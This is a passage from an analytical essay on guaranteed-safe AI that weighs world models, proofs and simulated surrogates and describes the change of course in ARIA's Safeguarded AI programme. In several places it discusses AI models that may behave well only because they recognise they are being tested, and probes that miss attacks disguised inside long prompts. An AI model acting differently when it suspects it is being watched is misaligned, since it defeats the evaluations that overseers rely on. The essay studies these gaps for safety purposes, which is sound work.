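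Defenders of the idea reply that, instead of predicting illness, the machine could refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This rule would be cautious enough to block some useful gene therapies, but it covers only one way to cause harm and would allow a virus that kills crops. A much more realistic suggestion is that experts draw up a list of permitted sequences, and engineers prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This is more realistic because the proof covers the machine, while the experts remain responsible for deciding what is harmful.

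Some critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that good enough world models are possible. But they overlook that an attacker, such as an AI trying to break into a network, has to predict only one method that works, while the verifier has to rule out every method. The AI's world model might also be as hard to read as its weights.

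Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage, because people can criticise a written assumption and check whether it still holds while the system runs. Writing assumptions down doesn't help with the ones nobody realised they were making.

### The streetlight objection

People who choose a model because it is tractable may look for failures only where they are easy to check for, and miss those that arise from the details the model leaves out.

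Sudden changes, rare events and human behaviour are hard to model, and they also cause many accidents. In the attribution graph for the disguised request for password-stealing software, for example, error terms hid almost everything that mattered for safety. Attackers can also look for whatever the model leaves out. Jaeger and Hardin's malicious program revealed a password through its timing, which its specification didn't mention.

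The usual reply, that an accurate model nobody can check gives no assurance either, is right about claims that something never happens. But people can still run such a model, and a single run can reveal a failure that the simple model leaves out. Fremont and colleagues had no proof about the real car, but 23 runs on a track revealed a near miss in a test that had passed comfortably in simulation.

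The strength of the objection depends on how the surrogate handles the details it omits. Schön and colleagues left out the other car's direction of travel and let an imaginary adversary choose it, so if the direction matters, the proof fails and the engineers find out. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight. Their proof still succeeds even if the intruder's turns matter, and readers can't tell from the proof that they do.

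So the objection is strong when engineers delete behaviour from a model, and much weaker when they replace it with a wider range of behaviour. If deletion is the only way to get a proof, they can list what they deleted and concentrate their tests there. For the collision-avoidance system, they would test turning intruders, noisy sensors and late responses. But engineers can't list or widen behaviour they haven't thought of, so neither method would have been certain to reveal the moon.

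### Which false assumptions are acceptable

Philosophers of science have long asked when a false assumption in a model does no harm. In 1981, Alan Musgrave pointed out that "there is no air resistance" can express three different claims. As a *negligibility assumption*, it means air makes no noticeable difference, which is true of a steel ball falling from a table. As a *domain assumption*, it means the theory applies only where there is no air, such as on the moon. As a *heuristic assumption*, it means the theory is a first step and a later version will include air resistance.

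The three claims need different evidence. A scientist can test a negligibility assumption by measuring the effect of air, but a user of the theory has to check a domain assumption for each new case. Someone who makes a heuristic assumption shouldn't rely on the results until the later version of the theory exists. Musgrave also described how scientists retreat from one claim to another, as when air turns out to affect the result and they say that the theory was only for places without air.

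Frank Hindriks uses the term *tractability assumptions* for assumptions that people make because they can't solve a problem without them. That need explains why someone made the assumption but doesn't show that the result is right. Before relying on the result, people need evidence that the assumption has a negligible effect on it or holds in the case at hand. Tractability depends on the available tools, so assumptions that people needed in 2020 may be unnecessary now that AI can write long proofs.

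The six straight pieces in the water tank model began as a simplifying assumption, made because SpaceEx can't handle the curve. But the finished surrogate relies only on the rate being within a proved distance of the lines. Abate and colleagues replaced a false assumption with a true but less precise one, so they didn't have to argue that the error is negligible.

The assumption behind the Gemini probe that averages its score over a whole prompt changed in the way Musgrave describes. Averaging works if the harmless text around an attack makes little difference, which is a negligibility assumption. Kramár and colleagues found that this holds for many short prompts but fails badly for long ones. The probe could still be useful to an operator who limits prompt length, which would make it a domain assumption. Kramár and colleagues instead replaced the average with a better design, so for them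 it was in effect a heuristic assumption.

Testers who use Petri's simulated environments assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not its surroundings are real. They assume this for tractability, because they can't let an agent attack real people. They can't call the effect of simulation negligible, because nobody has measured it well. A domain assumption would limit the conclusion to situations that the model can't distinguish from tests, and most real use may fall outside that domain. For now it is best to treat the assumption as heuristic, which means that a clean result is provisional.

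In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins suggested another way to deal with false assumptions. If several models make different simplifications but lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In the heat benchmark, for example, the coarse grid gave a highest temperature of 0.0297 at the centre of the block, and the fine grid gave 0.0116. If the safety limit were 0.05, both results would be below it, and the engineer would conclude from either grid that the block is safe. If the limit were 0.02, only the fine grid's result would be below it, and the engineer would know that the answer depends on the grid.

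Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves nothing if they are all wrong in the same way. This is a serious problem for simulated environments, since the model being tested may behave well in ten different ones because it recognises each as a test. Agreement between surrogates is better evidence when their weaknesses differ, as with a simulation that is easy to recognise and a log of real use that contains few dangerous situations.

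The philosopher Nancy Cartwright warns against assuming that a rigorous result in a model applies outside it. Economists often add assumptions so they can derive a result with certainty, and the result may then depend on those assumptions. The argument about the real economy is only as strong as its weakest premise, however rigorous the derivation. Her warning applies to controlled experiments as well as proofs, including a simulated scenario repeated thousands of times.

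### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

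Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, reports that the programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. She also says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

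ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. Existing projects could finish, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains using interviews with more than 80 people who work in them. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed open funding for cybersecurity and several active theory projects. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who helped develop the water-tank surrogate, lead two of the theory projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

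ARIA says it made the change because AI is advancing quickly and cyberattacks are an urgent threat, though critics might see it as an admission that world models of physical systems are too hard to build. The programme still intends to return to physical systems as its tools improve. But the change moves the work to an area where the gap between model and system is unusually small, because the code that people verify is close to what the computer runs. Most of the remaining gap is the kind that Fetzer described.

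Dalrymple's leading example is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A proof could show that the firewall blocks every message its rules forbid, but not that the rules are right or that the grid stays stable. This is a good use of a checkable model, because attackers exploit faults in such software. But verifying a firewall won't test whether people can build a cautious and useful model of a power grid, let alone of human society.

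### Choosing the model and the gap together

People who choose a model first because it is checkable may find out only later that they can't bound its error, or that doing so takes more work than the original problem. For the jet engine, certifying the surrogate's error took far longer than verifying the original equation.

A better rule is to compare models by the total uncertainty they leave about the real system. Suppose engineers need a limit on how often a machine fails and have three candidate models. The figures in the table are invented. For the models without a proof, the first column of figures is the 95 per cent limit from random runs with no failures.

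| Model | Failure rate in the model, at most | Added by the gap, at most | Failure rate of the machine, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with a proof | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Intermediate, 1,000 runs | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Detailed, 50 runs | 6% | 0.1% | 6.1% |

The intermediate model is best here, although it is neither the easiest to check nor the most accurate. The ranking would change if the engineers could reduce the simple model's gap, for example by restricting the machine to conditions the model describes well. It would also change if an attacker could choose the conditions, because the random runs would then provide little evidence about the cases that matter.

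Besides accuracy and checkability, it matters whether a model states its assumptions. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model built for prediction may leave them unstated. A driving model, for example, might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how much visibility the car needs. A less accurate model that states a minimum visibility can be more useful for safety, because the car can check visibility as it drives and slow down when it falls below that minimum.

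Nobody can yet bound the gap between any of the available surrogates and an AI agent that may recognise its tests. Checking a surrogate more rigorously would only strengthen the conclusions about the surrogate itself. Until someone can bound the gap, developers have more to gain from measuring how the agent's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and from limiting what it can do if the surrogate is wrong.
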